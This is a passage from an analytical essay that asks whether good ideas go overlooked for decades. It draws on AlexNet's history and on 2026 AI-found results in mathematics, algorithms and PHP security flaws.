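Neural networks are a well-known example of a neglected approach in machine learning. By 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues were using convolutional neural networks, which are suited to images, to read handwritten digits. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recall in their 2015 review, *Deep Learning*, that most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks by the late 1990s. A few groups kept working on them. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in ImageNet, a contest for labelling photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

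The field recognised what convolutional networks like AlexNet could do more than twenty years after the first ones were built, but only a few years after everything AlexNet needed became available. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on graphics cards that earlier researchers didn't have. The photographs came from the ImageNet collection, which first appeared in 2009.

AlexNet's leap in results was also modest by historical standards. The winning error rate fell by about 2.4 percentage points between the first two contests, in 2010 and 2011, and then by more than 10 in 2012. At the earlier rate, that second drop would have taken over four years, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. AI Impacts finds no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress, though the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

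There had also been a warning in 2011, when a Swiss team's convolutional networks recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. Computer-vision researchers who followed the traffic-sign contest could have seen the approach improving before it took over their own contest, ImageNet. Within two years of AlexNet, nearly all the leading ImageNet entries used convolutional networks.

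This case partly supports both sides. Most researchers neglected the approach that turned out best, and a group outside the mainstream showed what it could do. But the first clear win put it only a few years ahead, and the much larger gains came later, from many labs working on the same method. The neglect may have delayed progress by more than those few years, since more people working on neural networks in the 2000s might have built the datasets and software sooner, but we can't determine this from the contest results.

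### What AI found in 2026

AI models provide a new test, because they can search where people have already spent decades. When a model finds something people missed, it may have tried ideas that people tend not to have, in which case people's attempts were probably too alike. Or it may have made more attempts or followed each one further, and people may have searched in the right places but not made enough attempts.

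On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

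The proof's novelty doesn't show that the model searches differently from people. Any proof of a problem that experts have failed to solve for 24 years is likely to contain something new, since they had already tried what they knew. Novelty would be just as likely if the model had worked through thousands of unpromising constructions until one worked. OpenAI also proved L = BPL, a result about randomness and memory. Success on more than one famous problem suggests greater general ability, though it doesn't rule out that the model also approaches problems in usefully different ways from people.

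The number of failed attempts would be better evidence. If the model found the construction in one of its first ten tries, it probably has a much better chance per draw than people do. If it needed a million, the size of the search mattered more.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect a whole network. Its running time is at most proportional to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. According to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

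Researchers had already come very close to the ideal running time. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle published a method that exceeds it by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network anyone could build. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method and proved it as fast as any that uses the costs of links only by comparing them, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new method is also of this kind, theirs must have been equally fast all along, up to a constant factor.

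Searching harder seems the more natural explanation here. The remaining gap had almost no practical value, so few people had a reason to spend years on it, while a model could work on it for little money. The example also shows that a result people missed for decades need not be a large improvement, since this one will hardly help computers connect networks any faster.

The third case had much larger practical stakes. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

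PHP's code is public, so anyone could have looked for these flaws. An AI model can read all of it with the same care, whereas people get tired and tend to concentrate on the parts they think are risky. The model's search is more thorough, but it is also different if it reaches code that nobody had examined closely. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes despite working separately, and reviewers could share blind spots too. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether experts had read the faulty code and missed the problem, or had never read it.

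None of the three cases is a strong counterexample to Christiano's argument, which allows for overlooked improvements when few people are looking or the finder gains little. Few people work on the theory of algorithms, and it pays little compared with AI development. The flaws in PHP affected much of the internet, but a researcher who finds one receives a tiny fraction of what the repair is worth to everyone else. An AI lab keeps much more of the value of a better training method, so it has a stronger reason to look for one. Mathematics is also unusually prone to leaps, because a proof with one missing step proves nothing, while a slightly worse AI model is still useful.

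The cases make it harder to assume that a problem is exhausted because experts have worked on it for decades. They also suggest that AI could help find any neglected methods in AI research sooner, either by increasing the number of draws or by raising the chance that each succeeds. If every lab's models have similar blind spots, the extra draws will help less, and all the models could miss some of the same methods.

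We can't estimate how often a good idea goes unfound from the bat, the suitcase, the superconductors and the 2026 results, because people chose each example after somebody had found what others missed. If AI models solved 20 old problems, that could be 20 out of 25 or 20 out of 20,000. A fairer test would take a random sample of old problems or widely used programs, give AI models a fixed budget for each, and record the failures as well. Even then, we couldn't distinguish an idea that both people and models overlook from one that doesn't exist.
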